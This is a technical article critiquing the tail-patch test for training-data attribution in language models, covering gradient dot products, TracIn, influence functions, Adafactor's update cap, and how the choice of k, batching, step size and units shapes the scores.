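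Chang and colleagues, whose models date from 2024, saw signs that the gap may narrow as models improve. TrackStar's MRR rose with both model size and the amount of training, which they take as evidence that more capable models rely more on passages that state the fact. But MRR reflects only which passages TrackStar ranked highly. The evidence would be more convincing with tail-patch scores for the T-REx sentences at each model size, which could show whether the effect of those sentences grows.

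In 2026, Li and colleagues ran the test on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B. Their method, LoRIF, scored 0.986% on the smaller model and 0.391% on the larger one, roughly twice the scores of LoGRA, the method of Choe and colleagues. LoRIF's passages were also rated more relevant. When a language model rated the top passage for each query from 1 to 5, LoRIF scored 3.04 against LoGRA's 2.49 on OLMo, and 2.91 against 2.24 on Apertus. But the candidates were fine-tuning examples, the queries were long responses, and the comparison didn't include BM25, so the experiment doesn't show whether keyword search would still find more of the facts, and affect the model less, at 70 billion parameters.

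## What does one extra training step measure, mathematically?

To a first approximation, a tail-patch step measures how well the gradient of the loss on the proponent aligns with the gradient of the loss on the query. Gradient-based attribution methods compute something very similar. This makes their scores easier to interpret, but it also means the test may be unfair to other methods.

Suppose the step is plain gradient descent, which moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on the proponent $z$:

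$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the move is small, we can estimate the new loss on the query $q$ by multiplying how far each weight moved by how fast the query's loss rises with that weight, and adding up the results:

$$L(q; \theta') \approx L(q; \theta) + \nabla L(q) \cdot (\theta' - \theta)$$

Log-likelihood is the loss with its sign flipped, so substituting the first equation into the second gives

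$$\log p(y_q \mid x_q; \theta') - \log p(y_q \mid x_q; \theta) \approx \eta \, \nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

The gain in log-likelihood is about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the step lowers the loss on the query if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative.

For example, a model with only two weights might have a gradient of (3, 4) for the query, (30, 0) for passage A and (0.6, 0.8) for passage B. The dot products with the query's gradient are 3 × 30 + 4 × 0 = 90 for A and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 for B. With a learning rate of 0.001, a step on A raises the query's log-likelihood by about 0.09 and a step on B raises it by about 0.005. The step on A has the larger effect because A's gradient is 30 times as long as B's, even though B's gradient points in the same direction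 as the query's.

The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. The next term in the expansion is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\, \eta^2\, \nabla L(z)^\top H_q \nabla L(z)$$

where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. This term grows with the square of the step's length, so it matters most for passages with large gradients. If $H_q$ is the identity matrix and the learning rate is 0.2, the dot product predicts a gain of 18 for A, but the correction is also 18 and the real gain is zero. The step has overshot. For B, the predicted gain is 1 and the correction only 0.02.

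*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) checked the approximation on a network with 240,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. For 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step had a correlation of 0.978. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted changes are the right size, and a result from such a small network is weak evidence about an 8-billion-parameter model with a different optimizer.

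The tail-patch test doesn't need the approximation, because the experimenter measures the probability before and after a real step. The formula is useful for interpreting the result.

### One term of the TracIn sum

Garima and colleagues derived the same dot product for an attribution method called TracIn. They started by defining a passage's ideal influence as the total amount by which the training steps that use it lower the query's loss. If each step uses one passage, the influences of all the passages sum exactly to the total drop in the query's loss during training.

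For example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.4 on "USA". If training raises the probability of "USA" to 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.9. The ideal influences of all the training passages must then add up to this drop of about 9.5, with some of them negative. Garima and colleagues call passages with positive influence proponents and those with negative influence opponents. The word "proponent" in the tail-patch test comes from this usage.

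Computing the ideal influence would require knowing the query before training begins. TracIn instead replaces each reduction with its first-order estimate:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t \, \nabla L(q; \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z; \theta_t)$$

The sum runs over the steps $t$ that used passage $z$, and $\theta_t$ is the weights just before each step. A tail-patch step under plain gradient descent has the same form as one term in this sum, with the final checkpoint in place of $\theta_t$. Chang and colleagues trained for two passes through C4, so TracIn's sum for a C4 passage would have two terms. A tail-patch step measures the effect of training on the passage a third time.

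The two earlier visits were also part of large batches. When a step uses $b$ passages and averages their gradients, TracIn divides each passage's term by $b$. A tail-patch step uses one proponent alone, so with plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, the proponent would have 1,024 times the weight it had in a pretraining batch.

Even TracIn's sum takes too much computation for a long training run, because it requires replaying every step. The practical version, TracInCP, adds up the dot products at a handful of saved checkpoints instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues warn that using only the final checkpoint can give noisy results, and the tail-patch test uses only that one.

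They also suggest that TracInCP can be read as estimating the influence a passage would have had if the model had been trained on it at each checkpoint. On this reading, the passage need not have been in the training data, so the method can be applied to the Wikipedia sentences that Chang and colleagues used as candidates.

A tail-patch step starts from the same fixed checkpoint for every passage, so it gives two identical passages the same score. TracInCP also gives them the same score, but *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the ideal version of TracIn almost certainly gives them different scores, because the model trains on them at different moments.

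### How does this differ from an influence function?

An influence function estimates how a model will have changed once it has fully adjusted to a change in its training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang start with a model whose weights $\theta^*$ minimize the average training loss, so the gradient of that loss is zero. They then give passage $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in that loss and work out where the new minimum lies.

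At the new minimum, the gradient of the average loss and the extra gradient from $z$ must cancel. Near the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss is roughly the Hessian $H$ times the distance moved. This gives

$$H(\theta_\epsilon - \theta^*) + \epsilon \nabla L(z) \approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_\epsilon - \theta^* \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The query's log-likelihood therefore changes by about

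$$\epsilon \, \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training passages, gives the estimated effect of deleting $z$ and retraining. For C4, the change in weight would be one part in 365 million.

A gradient step on $z$ moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on $z$, regardless of the effect on the rest of the training data. The inverse Hessian accounts for that effect by scaling down movement in directions where the training loss curves steeply. Suppose the training loss in the two-weight example curves 100 times as steeply along the first weight as along the second, so that $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The correction lowers A's score from 90 to 0.9, because all of A's effect lies along the steep direction. B's score falls only from 5 to about 3.2, so B now ranks above A.

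The two measures can disagree about whether an example helps. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell images of the digit 1 from images of the digit 7. The pixel values are never negative, so the gradient dot product between two images of a 7 can't be negative. A gradient step on a training 7 will therefore never lower the model's predicted probability that a test 7 is a 7. But the influence function correctly identifies many training 7s as harmful, meaning that removing one and retraining makes the model better at recognising the test image. Such a 7 may look so different from the test image that, once the model has adjusted to fit it, the test image looks less like a typical 7.

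The tail-patch test and leave-one-out retraining also disagree about repeated passages. If a notice appears on thousands of web pages, deleting one copy and retraining will probably change nothing, since the other copies remain. Garima and colleagues regard this as a weakness of leave-one-out, because the copies may be very influential as a group. A tail-patch step on one copy measures the effect of seeing the text again, however many other copies there are. But a large effect doesn't show that removing that copy from the training data would have changed the model.

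Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which has only one minimum. Large neural networks satisfy neither condition. For these networks, *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the influence function as the model's response to giving a passage more weight in the loss while keeping the model's parameters and its predictions on reference data close to their old values. Under this interpretation, the influence function is closer to a tail-patch step, because both measure a local change from the finished model rather than the effect of retraining from scratch.

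The main difference is that the inverse curvature gives less weight to directions in which a small move would change many predictions, while a tail-patch step has no penalty for changing predictions on other text.

### What does the optimizer change?

The derivation so far assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with optimizers that change both the direction and the length of the step. Garima and colleagues point out that the dot product formula must then change too. The more general version is

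$$\log p(y_q \mid x_q; \theta') - \log p(y_q \mid x_q; \theta) \approx -\nabla L(q) \cdot (\theta' - \theta)$$

This holds for any small update. The only question is what update the optimizer produces from the proponent's gradient.

Adam, a common optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so weights that usually have large gradients don't dominate the step. It also uses momentum, which averages the current gradient with earlier ones. If the momentum setting is 0.9, the proponent contributes only a tenth of this average, and earlier batches contribute the rest. A tail-patch step with Adam's saved state would then partly continue the old training run, whichever passage the experimenter had chosen. Chang and colleagues didn't have this problem, because their version of Adafactor keeps no average of past gradients.

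Adafactor also divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, but stores the sizes more compactly. In *Adafactor*, Shazeer and Stern (2018) added a cap on the update because the stored sizes can become outdated when the model changes quickly, which leads to steps that are much too large. In one translation experiment without a warm-up period, the cap raised the score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 0.1, an almost complete failure, to 21.5.

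For a weight matrix $W$ with gradient $G$, the rule is

$$U = \frac{G}{\sqrt{\hat V}}, \qquad W' = W - \alpha \, \frac{U}{\max(1,\ \text{RMS}(U)/d)}$$

where $\hat V$ holds the running estimates of the squared gradients and RMS is the root mean square, a measure of the typical size of the entries. If the RMS of $U$ is greater than the threshold $d$, Adafactor shrinks the whole update until its RMS equals $d$. Shazeer and Stern recommend $d = 1$. They also recommend making the step size $\alpha$ proportional to the typical size of the weights in the matrix. With both settings and a learning rate of 0.0023, the RMS change in a matrix can't exceed about 0.23% of the RMS of its weights, however large the proponent's gradient is.

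Adafactor caps the size of the update itself. Ordinary gradient clipping limits the gradient before the optimizer rescales it, so the update can still be large.

In the two-weight example, the cap reverses the order of the passages. The next table shows each update multiplied by the query's gradient, leaving out the learning rate. For simplicity, the typical gradient size is 1 for both weights.

| How the optimizer scales the update | Passage A | Passage B |
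|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 90 | 5 |
| Every update scaled to length 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Adafactor's cap with $d = 1$ | 4.2 | 5 |

Scaling A's update to length 1 turns (30, 0) into (1, 0), whose dot product with (3, 4) is 3. B's update already has length 1. Adafactor instead shrinks only updates whose RMS exceeds the threshold. The RMS of (30, 0) is about 21.2, so Adafactor shrinks A's update to about (1.41, 0). The RMS of (0.6, 0.8) is about 0.71, so B's update stays the same. B's update has the larger dot product with (3, 4) under either rule.

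It is less clear how often the cap applies in a real tail-patch step. Adafactor estimates the typical gradient size from whole batches, while the tail-patch step uses one passage. If the training code averages the loss over a batch, many of the differences between passages cancel out, and with 1,024 independent sequences the random part of the gradient shrinks by a factor of 32, the square root of 1,024. The gradient of a single passage could then be up to about 32 times as large as Adafactor's estimates, and the cap would apply almost every time.

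Updating the estimates during the step wouldn't help much. Under Shazeer and Stern's recommended schedule, a new squared gradient gets a weight of about 0.00006 after 187,000 steps, the length of Chang and colleagues' pretraining run. Even a squared gradient a thousand times the usual size would raise the running estimate by only about 6%.

But if the training code sums the loss over a batch instead of averaging it, one passage usually has a smaller gradient than a batch. The cap might then never apply, and a passage with a larger gradient would still produce a larger step. Chang and colleagues list the optimizer, Adafactor, and its learning rate, but not the clipping threshold or how they normalized the loss.

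### Why did the gradient dot product score so low on C4?

If a tail-patch step were a small step of plain gradient descent with exact gradients, the ten passages with the highest dot products would produce the largest possible average gain for any query. Yet on C4, the dot product scored only +0.04%, while gradient cosine, which is the dot product divided by the gradients' lengths, scored +1.95%.

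The C4 dot product differs slightly from the one in the formula because Chang and colleagues had already divided every weight's gradient by its typical size, for both the query and the passage. An actual Adafactor step does this only for the passage. The gap was much smaller on the Wikipedia sentences, where they also tested gradients without this rescaling.

Chang and colleagues' explanation is that normalization removes noise, particularly long irrelevant passages with large gradients. Single Wikipedia sentences vary less in length than C4 passages, which is consistent with the smaller gap.

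They don't identify a specific source for the noise, but compressing the gradients is a plausible one. In an ideal random projection onto 65,536 numbers, the size Chang and colleagues used, the error in a dot product is typically about 1/256 of the product of the two lengths, so a passage with a gradient 50 times as long typically has an error 50 times as large. Among 365 million passages, some with long gradients will reach the top of the list through error alone, even if their true dot products are close to zero. Dividing by the gradient's length makes the typical error the same for every passage.

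Another possible explanation is the optimizer's cap on update size, though this is an inference from how Adafactor works, not a claim by Chang and colleagues. If the cap applies to most tail-patch steps, a longer gradient doesn't produce a longer step, so the size of the effect depends mainly on the step's direction, which cosine captures better than the dot product does. Ranking by dot product would then fill the list with passages like A, whose large gradients have little extra effect once the optimizer has shrunk the update.

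The match with cosine is only rough, because Adafactor caps the update to each weight matrix separately, whereas cosine divides by the length of the whole gradient. If the cap rarely applied, it would not explain the match.

The two explanations predict different results for an experiment that Chang and colleagues don't report. The experiment would repeat the test on the same lists of passages, using small steps of plain gradient descent. If the optimizer caused the poor results, the passages chosen by dot product should now do very well. If the dot products are mostly noise, those passages should still do badly. Calculating the top passages' dot products from uncompressed gradients would also help distinguish the explanations.

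Without these experiments, noise seems the safer explanation. Chang and colleagues saw that many of the top passages were irrelevant, and the noise explanation doesn't depend on unreported details of the training code. But both effects could be present, and both would favour the cosine.

The dot product didn't fail when Li and colleagues tested it on OLMo-3-7B. It scored 0.411%, about three quarters of LoGRA's 0.546%. They cut every candidate to at most 1,024 tokens, which limits how much the passages can differ in length. They also used a different training step, training on the top eight examples together with a hand-tuned learning rate. Their result suggests that the collapse on C4 came from the particular combination of corpus, compression and optimizer, not from the dot product alone.

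### Does the test favour gradient-based methods?

An obvious objection from the derivation is that the test favors gradient-based methods. A tail-patch step measures roughly the dot product of two gradients at the final checkpoint. Gradient-based methods rank passages by some version of the same quantity, often at the same checkpoint, while BM25 and Gecko do not.

An attribution method could take a tail-patch step on every passage in the corpus and rank the passages by the result. This would take an enormous amount of computation, but the method would get the highest possible score by definition, even if its top passages had little effect on the model during the original training run. So a high score can't by itself show that a method has found the passages the model learned from.

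This also affects the comparison with the sentences that T-REx labels as stating a fact. TrackStar selected its ten sentences from 19.6 million using an estimate close to what the test measures, while the labelled sentences were selected without regard to their gradients. We should expect some of TrackStar's lead just from picking the best candidates in such a large pool.

Li and colleagues' results also give the objection some support. The dot product came fairly close to LoGRA on the tail-patch test but did far worse on the linear datamodeling score, which compares a method's predictions with the outputs of retrained models. On GPT2-small, the dot product scored 0.058 and LoGRA scored 0.312. The two comparisons involve different models and datasets, so they don't prove that the tail-patch test is lenient towards the dot product, but they are what we would expect if it were. Li and colleagues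 suspect that RepSim does unusually badly on the tail-patch test because it isn't gradient-based.

Defenders of the test can reply that the step is a real intervention. The experimenter updates the weights with the actual optimizer and measures the resulting probability, so errors in the first-order approximation can't inflate the score. If TrackStar's passages raise the probability of "USA" more than BM25's do, the difference is a measured effect of training on those passages, regardless of how they were found.

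They can also point out that some gradient-based methods fail the test. TRAK's score on the Wikipedia sentences was slightly negative, and on C4 the dot product scored far below BM25, a keyword search method. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reports that BM25 also easily beat TrackStar on a variant of the test.

These failures are weaker evidence against the objection than they seem. Compression may have made the dot product a noisy estimate of the quantity the test measures, or the dot product may have predicted the wrong kind of step because the optimizer capped the updates. Either way, the winning method is the one that best predicts the tail-patch step, which was the objection.

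Curvature correction provides a slightly better argument that the test doesn't simply reward similarity to the formula for a plain gradient step. Adding the correction to gradient cosine raised the score on the Wikipedia sentences, although that formula has no inverse Hessian. If the test only rewarded similarity to the formula, the correction should have lowered the score. But the correction may have helped by removing noise or by imitating Adafactor's rescaling, which Chang and colleagues describe as a simple form of curvature correction. That rescaling also raised the score on its own, though by less.

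The reply therefore shows that the score measures a real effect and that the test can separate good gradient-based methods from bad ones, but not that the test is neutral between gradient-based methods and text search. When TrackStar beats BM25, its passages have a larger effect on the finished model in one step, but they may not have had a larger effect during pretraining.

Evidence for that stronger claim has to come from a test that doesn't reuse the final checkpoint's gradients. In one such test, Park and colleagues found that deleting the training examples selected by TRAK hurt the model far more than deleting those selected by BM25. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the advantage of gradient-based methods isn't just a product of the tail-patch test.

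## Which settings change the score?

On the Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar scored either +1.90% or +0.90%, depending on how many of its proponents Chang and colleagues counted. The model, the queries and the ranked lists were the same. Other researchers have since changed other settings too, including the model. Li and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 small in 2025. *LoRIF* uses OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, and *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text.

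| Model | Queries | Proponents per query | Training steps per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model trained on C4 | 5,415 short facts | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-2 small | 487 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens | 128 | 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1,000 generated responses | 8 | 1 |
| Apertus-70B | 1,000 generated responses | 48 | 1 |
| GPT-2 trained on 230 million tokens | 25 generated sentences | 10 | 1 |

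The researchers also used different step sizes and measured the change in different units, so comparing scores across rows means little.

### How many proponents should count?

Chang and colleagues recalculated their Wikipedia scores for four values of k:

| Proponents counted | TrackStar | BM25 | Gecko | T-REx labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | +1.90% | +0.81% | +0.94% | +0.89% |
| k = 3 | +1.40% | +0.59% | +0.59% | +0.71% |
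| k = 5 | +1.18% | +0.50% | +0.45% | +0.61% |
| k = 10 | +0.90% | +0.41% | +0.31% | +0.52% |

For the three ranking methods, the scores fall because sentences further down the list have smaller effects. The effects of TrackStar's top five sentences sum to 5 × 1.18 = 5.9 points and those of its top ten sum to 9.0, so the sentences ranked sixth to tenth average about 0.62 points each. The same calculation gives 0.32 for BM25 and 0.17 for Gecko.

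The choice of k also changes which text search method looks better. Gecko scores higher than BM25 at k = 1, the same at k = 3 and lower at k = 10. Without error bars, we can't tell whether this reversal is noise, but reporting only one of these rows would be misleading either way.

The k = 1 row suggests that irrelevant sentences further down the list, the worry raised earlier, don't explain BM25's low score. If they did, BM25 should nearly catch up when only its first sentence counts, but TrackStar's score is 2.3 times BM25's at k = 1, compared with 2.2 times at k = 10. Irrelevant sentences may still affect the k = 1 comparison, because BM25's mean reciprocal rank of 0.592 means that at most 59% of its first-ranked sentences were labeled as stating the fact.

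The column for the T-REx labels is harder to interpret. These sentences have no natural ranking, and few facts have ten of them.

The best value of k depends on what the developer plans to do with the list. A developer who reads the top one or two passages to debug an answer should care about k = 1, while one who filters out hundreds of passages before the next training run needs to know whether the lower-ranked passages are any good. An experimenter who takes a separate training step for each passage doesn't have to choose k in advance, because a run with k = 10 includes the results for every smaller k.

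### What happens when the passages share a step?

For GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues took a single step on one batch of a query's top 128 training sequences. They did the same in *LoRIF*, noting that it is much more efficient than taking a separate step for each passage.

In the simplest case, batching makes no difference to the average. Suppose the training code averages the gradients of the k passages and takes a small step of plain gradient descent. The gain in the query's log-likelihood is then about

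$$\eta\, \nabla L(q) \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla L(z_i) \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta\, \nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z_i)$$

The right-hand side is the average gain from k separate steps. If the code sums the gradients instead of averaging them, the gain from the batch is k times as large, or 128 times for 128 proponents.

This equality does not hold for optimizers that rescale the update. In the earlier two-weight example, the query's gradient was (3, 4), passage A's was (30, 0) and passage B's was (0.6, 0.8). If the optimizer scales every update to length 1, separate steps on A and B give 3 and 5 (leaving out the learning rate), which average 4. A batch first averages the two gradients to (15.3, 0.4), which is almost exactly A's direction, and gives only 3.1 after scaling. B is the better passage, but it has almost no effect on the batch because A's gradient is much longer.

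Testing passages as a batch also hides which ones raised the target's probability. Suppose the first passage in a list of eight raises it by 8 points and the other seven have no effect. In a second list, each of the eight passages raises it by 1 point. Both lists average +1 point, and a batch would give them roughly the same score. But for a developer who wants to know where an answer came from, the first list contains one useful passage and seven mistakes. A batch can also hide a passage that lowers the probability if the others raise it by more.

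Sometimes the experimenter wants to know the combined effect of the passages. A developer choosing extra data for fine-tuning will train on them together anyway, and Han and colleagues did something similar when they trained on hundreds of passages and measured accuracy on a task. But a good score for a batch of 128 is weak evidence about the top-ranked passage.

### How large should the step be?

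Chang and colleagues kept the learning rate and other settings from pretraining. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues argue that this isn't feasible for models trained on thousands of GPUs with very large batches. They instead tuned the learning rate and batch size by hand, looking for "meaningful parameter updates without model collapse". They settled on a learning rate of 0.00001 with 8 proponents for OLMo-3-7B, and 0.000003 with 48 proponents for Apertus-70B.

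Their results, with 95% confidence intervals from resampling the queries, were:

| Model | Method | Compression factor | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | RepSim | – | 0.144% ± 0.04 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Gradient dot product | 128 | 0.411% ± 0.04 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 128 | 0.546% ± 0.04 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 128 | 0.495% ± 0.05 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 16 | 0.986% ± 0.07 |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 512 | 0.177% ± 0.04 |
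| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 256 | 0.262% ± 0.03 |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 64 | 0.391% ± 0.04 |

LoRIF's best score is much lower on Apertus-70B (0.391%) than on OLMo-3-7B, but this isn't evidence that attribution gets harder as models grow, because the two tests used different settings. The learning rate for Apertus-70B was less than a third of the one for OLMo-3-7B, and for small steps the gain is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Scaling the Apertus score up in proportion would give about 1.3%, which is higher than the OLMo score. The scaled score isn't reliable either, because the Apertus test also used 48 proponents instead of 8 and more compressed gradients, and each model answered the prompts in its own words.

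Comparing methods on the same model is much safer, since every method gets the same learning rate, but a different learning rate could still change their order. In the two-weight example with plain gradient descent and an identity Hessian, a step on A gains $90\eta - 450\eta^2$ and a step on B gains $5\eta - 0.5\eta^2$. The step on A gains more at learning rates below about 0.19. Above that, it overshoots so far that the step on B gains more. A method that favours passages with large gradients could therefore score well at a small learning rate and badly at a large one.

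Experimenters can check the step size by repeating the test at half the learning rate. If the gains also halve, the step is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, and they can at least rule out overshooting. If the ranking of the methods changes, they should report both results. Choosing the learning rate on separate queries would also help prevent anyone from tuning it to favour one method.

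The compression factor in the table is a setting of the attribution method, not of the test. It is the factor by which the method shortens each side of a layer's gradient matrix, so lowering it from 128 to 16 keeps 64 times as many numbers. At the same factor, LoRIF scored slightly lower than LoGRA on OLMo-3-7B, with overlapping confidence intervals. LoRIF's large lead appears only with the longer gradients, which its more compact storage makes practical. Its 0.986% score applies to one configuration, and another scores half as much.

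The score also depends on how much of each training example the step uses. Li and colleagues cut each candidate to 1,024 tokens for OLMo-3-7B and 512 for Apertus-70B. In fine-tuning examples for reasoning models, the answer often comes at the end, so cutting them may remove the part that matters most. If the tail-patch step uses the shortened text, the score measures only the effect of each example's opening part.

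### How much do the queries matter?

The mix of easy and hard queries can change a score even if nothing else changes. Chang and colleagues split their Wikipedia results by whether the model had answered the question correctly:

| Passages | Facts the model got right | Facts the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx labels | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25 | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| Gecko | +0.21% | +0.54% |
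| TrackStar | +0.69% | +1.42% |

The model got about 71% of these test facts right, compared with 32.4% on the full dataset. If the test facts had the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full dataset, and the average score within each group stayed the same, TrackStar's score would be about +1.18% instead of +0.90%.

The mix of facts the model knew and facts it got wrong also affects the main finding. For facts the model already knew, TrackStar's sentences had 2.2 times the effect of the sentences labelled as stating the fact. For facts it got wrong, they had only 1.3 times the effect. A test set made up mostly of facts the model got wrong would therefore have shown a much smaller gap between the two sets of sentences.

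### Probability or log-likelihood?

How much the unit matters depends on where the targets start. A rise of 0.9 percentage points is a log-likelihood gain of about 0.166 from a starting probability of 0.05, but only about 0.011 from 0.80. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, this is enough to reverse the order of two methods that each help with one of two queries:

| | Query starting at 0.80 | Query starting at 0.05 | Mean rise in points | Mean gain in log-likelihood |
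|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.83 | 0.05 | +1.5 | +0.018 |
| Method Y | 0.80 | 0.06 | +0.5 | +0.091 |

Method X wins by a factor of three in probability, and method Y wins by a factor of five in log-likelihood. Both units are valid. Probability is easier to explain, and it gives little weight to a target that becomes slightly more likely but remains very unlikely. Log-likelihood is closer to what training optimizes, but a few targets with tiny starting probabilities can dominate the average. Reporting both would take almost no extra work, because the experimenter has already recorded the probabilities before and after the step.

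The relative, unsigned measure that *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses for open-ended text is a third option:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{|p'(q) - p(q)|}{p(q)}$$

Here $p(q)$ is the target's likelihood before the step and $p'(q)$ is its likelihood after. Dividing by the starting likelihood keeps the number readable for long texts, whose likelihoods are tiny. Ignoring the sign is a bigger problem, because a step that raises the likelihood from 0.40 to 0.44 and a step that lowers it from 0.40 to 0.36 both count as 10%. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a passage that supports the text from one that works against it.

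Ignoring the sign also means that the effects of useless passages don't average out to zero. If random passages raise half of the targets by 10% and lower the other half by 10%, the signed average is 0% but the unsigned average is 10%. This probably explains part of the 8.8% that random passages scored in that study. BM25's 57.0% is far above that, so ignoring the sign can't explain its lead, although we can't tell from the score alone how many of those changes were increases.

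### What does "probability" mean for a long answer?

Absolute changes in probability are useless for long targets. If each token in a 500-token response has a probability of about 0.7, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-77}$, and no training step that leaves the model intact will raise that by 0.986 percentage points.

Yet 0.986% is LoRIF's score on OLMo-3-7B, where the queries are responses that the model generated itself. Li and colleagues describe the metric as the increase in the probability of the target sequence, but their description gives no formula for long responses. The possible readings are very far apart:

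| What 0.986% could mean | Effect on a 500-token response |
|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood rises by 0.00986 | About 1% more likely |
| Average log-likelihood per token rises by 0.00986 | About 140 times more likely |
| Typical token probability rises from 0.700 to 0.710 | About 1,100 times more likely |

An average per token seems plausible, because Li and colleagues average the loss over tokens when they compare predictions with retrained models. This is a guess, but readers can check the exact definition in their public code. The definition is also unclear for the scores on GPT-2 small. Those targets are Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens, so scores of several percent can't be absolute rises in the probability of a whole passage.

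The unclear unit hardly affects the comparison between LoRIF and LoGRA on the same model, as long as both used the same formula, but it makes the size of the effect impossible to judge. A sum over tokens also gives long responses more weight than an average does, so it would favor a method that works best on long responses.

### How much would random passages score?

To find out how much of a score comes from the choice of passages, the experimenter can repeat the test with random ones.

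Li and colleagues included this control in 2025. Their paper proposes learning how much weight an attribution method should give to each part of the network, such as a layer. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch on 232,585 sequences and ran the test with and without the learned weights:

| Method | Without weights | With weights | Average change per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.39% | – | – |
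| TracIn | 4.66% | 5.60% | +0.94 ± 0.17 |
| EK-FAC | 5.54% | 6.09% | +0.55 ± 0.11 |
| LoGRA | 6.34% | 6.54% | +0.20 ± 0.09 |
| TRAK | 7.77% | 7.88% | +0.10 ± 0.05 |

Random passages scored 0.39%, about a twelfth of the lowest score for an attribution method, so nearly all of each method's score in this experiment came from its choice of passages. Li and colleagues learned the weights on text other than the test queries, so fitting the weights to those queries doesn't explain the improvement.

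The last column is a good way to compare two versions of a method. Some queries respond much more to a training step than others with both versions, and taking the difference for each query removes most of this variation. This is how Li and colleagues could detect an improvement as small as 0.10 points for TRAK.

*LoRIF*'s results table has no row for random passages. This matters little for the LoRIF method's score of 0.986% on OLMo-3-7B, but it makes RepSim's 0.144% hard to judge, since random passages might score as high. Without that baseline, ratios are also unreliable. On Apertus-70B, LoRIF's 0.391% is 2.2 times LoGRA's 0.177%. If random passages scored 0.1%, the gains over random would be 0.291 and 0.077 points, a ratio of 3.8. The difference between the two methods would still be 0.214 points, so it is safer to quote the difference.

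An experimenter who subtracts the random change from a method's score should state the sign convention, because the sign depends on whether the score is measured in log-likelihood or loss. If a step raises a target's probability from 0.400 to 0.418, the log-likelihood rises by 0.044 and the loss falls by 0.044. If a step on random text lowers the loss by 0.010, the gain over random is +0.034 in log-likelihood or −0.034 in loss, and both mean that the method worked.

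*STRIDE* uses both sign conventions to describe its attribution method, which models how training data shifts a network's activations. It defines the effect of a set of examples as the loss with the examples minus the loss without them, so a helpful set has a negative effect. But when it simulates training on a set, it subtracts the new loss from the old one, so a helpful set has a positive effect.

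The choice of random passages also matters. If the proponents are long documents and the random passages are short, the difference in length could produce some of the gain. Using random passages of similar length would rule this out. For the Carleton College query, a stricter control would use passages that contain "USA" but have nothing to do with colleges. If TrackStar's passages score higher than those, they must do more than make the model more likely to write "USA".

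### Did the step change unrelated predictions?

Random passages show whether the ranking beats chance, but not whether a step affected only the query. To find that out, the experimenter can check other prompts after the same step. Suppose the model gives "USA" a probability of 0.400 for Carleton College in Minnesota and, wrongly, 0.350 for Carleton University in Ottawa. These numbers are invented:

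| Passage | "USA" for Carleton College | "USA" for Carleton University | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of colleges in Minnesota | 0.400 → 0.418 | 0.350 → 0.352 | +1.6 points |
| Web form with "USA" after "country" | 0.400 → 0.418 | 0.350 → 0.368 | 0 |

The list and the web form both score +1.8 points on the original test. The control shows that training on the list improved the model's knowledge of Carleton College, while training on the web form only made it output "USA" more often. The 2024 results lack this evidence, so it is unclear whether TrackStar's passages supported the fact or only the word.

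The control prompt should start from a probability similar to the test prompt's. If the model gave "USA" a probability of only 0.001 for Carleton University, even a strong general boost to the word would add little in percentage points, and the web form's effect would look specific to Carleton College.

Other prompts would catch other side effects. A prompt about a different college in the USA would show whether the passage helps with American colleges in general. Such a general effect isn't necessarily a fault, since a model can reasonably learn that colleges in Minnesota are in the USA. The loss on a sample of ordinary text would show whether the step damaged the model. That check would be especially useful after tuning the learning rate by hand, because a step can raise the target's probability while making the model worse at predicting other text.

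These controls need no further training. After taking the step for one query, the experimenter only has to run the model on each additional prompt. Chang and colleagues' test set suits this well because it contains many facts that share an answer or a relation.

### What should a paper report?

Another researcher can interpret a tail-patch score, and try to reproduce it, if the paper gives:

- the checkpoint, the optimizer, the learning rate, and whether the optimizer kept its saved state from training;
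- the value of k, whether the passages shared a step, and whether the code summed or averaged their losses;
- the length at which it cut the passages, and which of their tokens counted towards the loss;
- the number and type of queries, their wording, and the range of starting probabilities;
- the exact formula for the change, including how it handles long targets and which sign means success;
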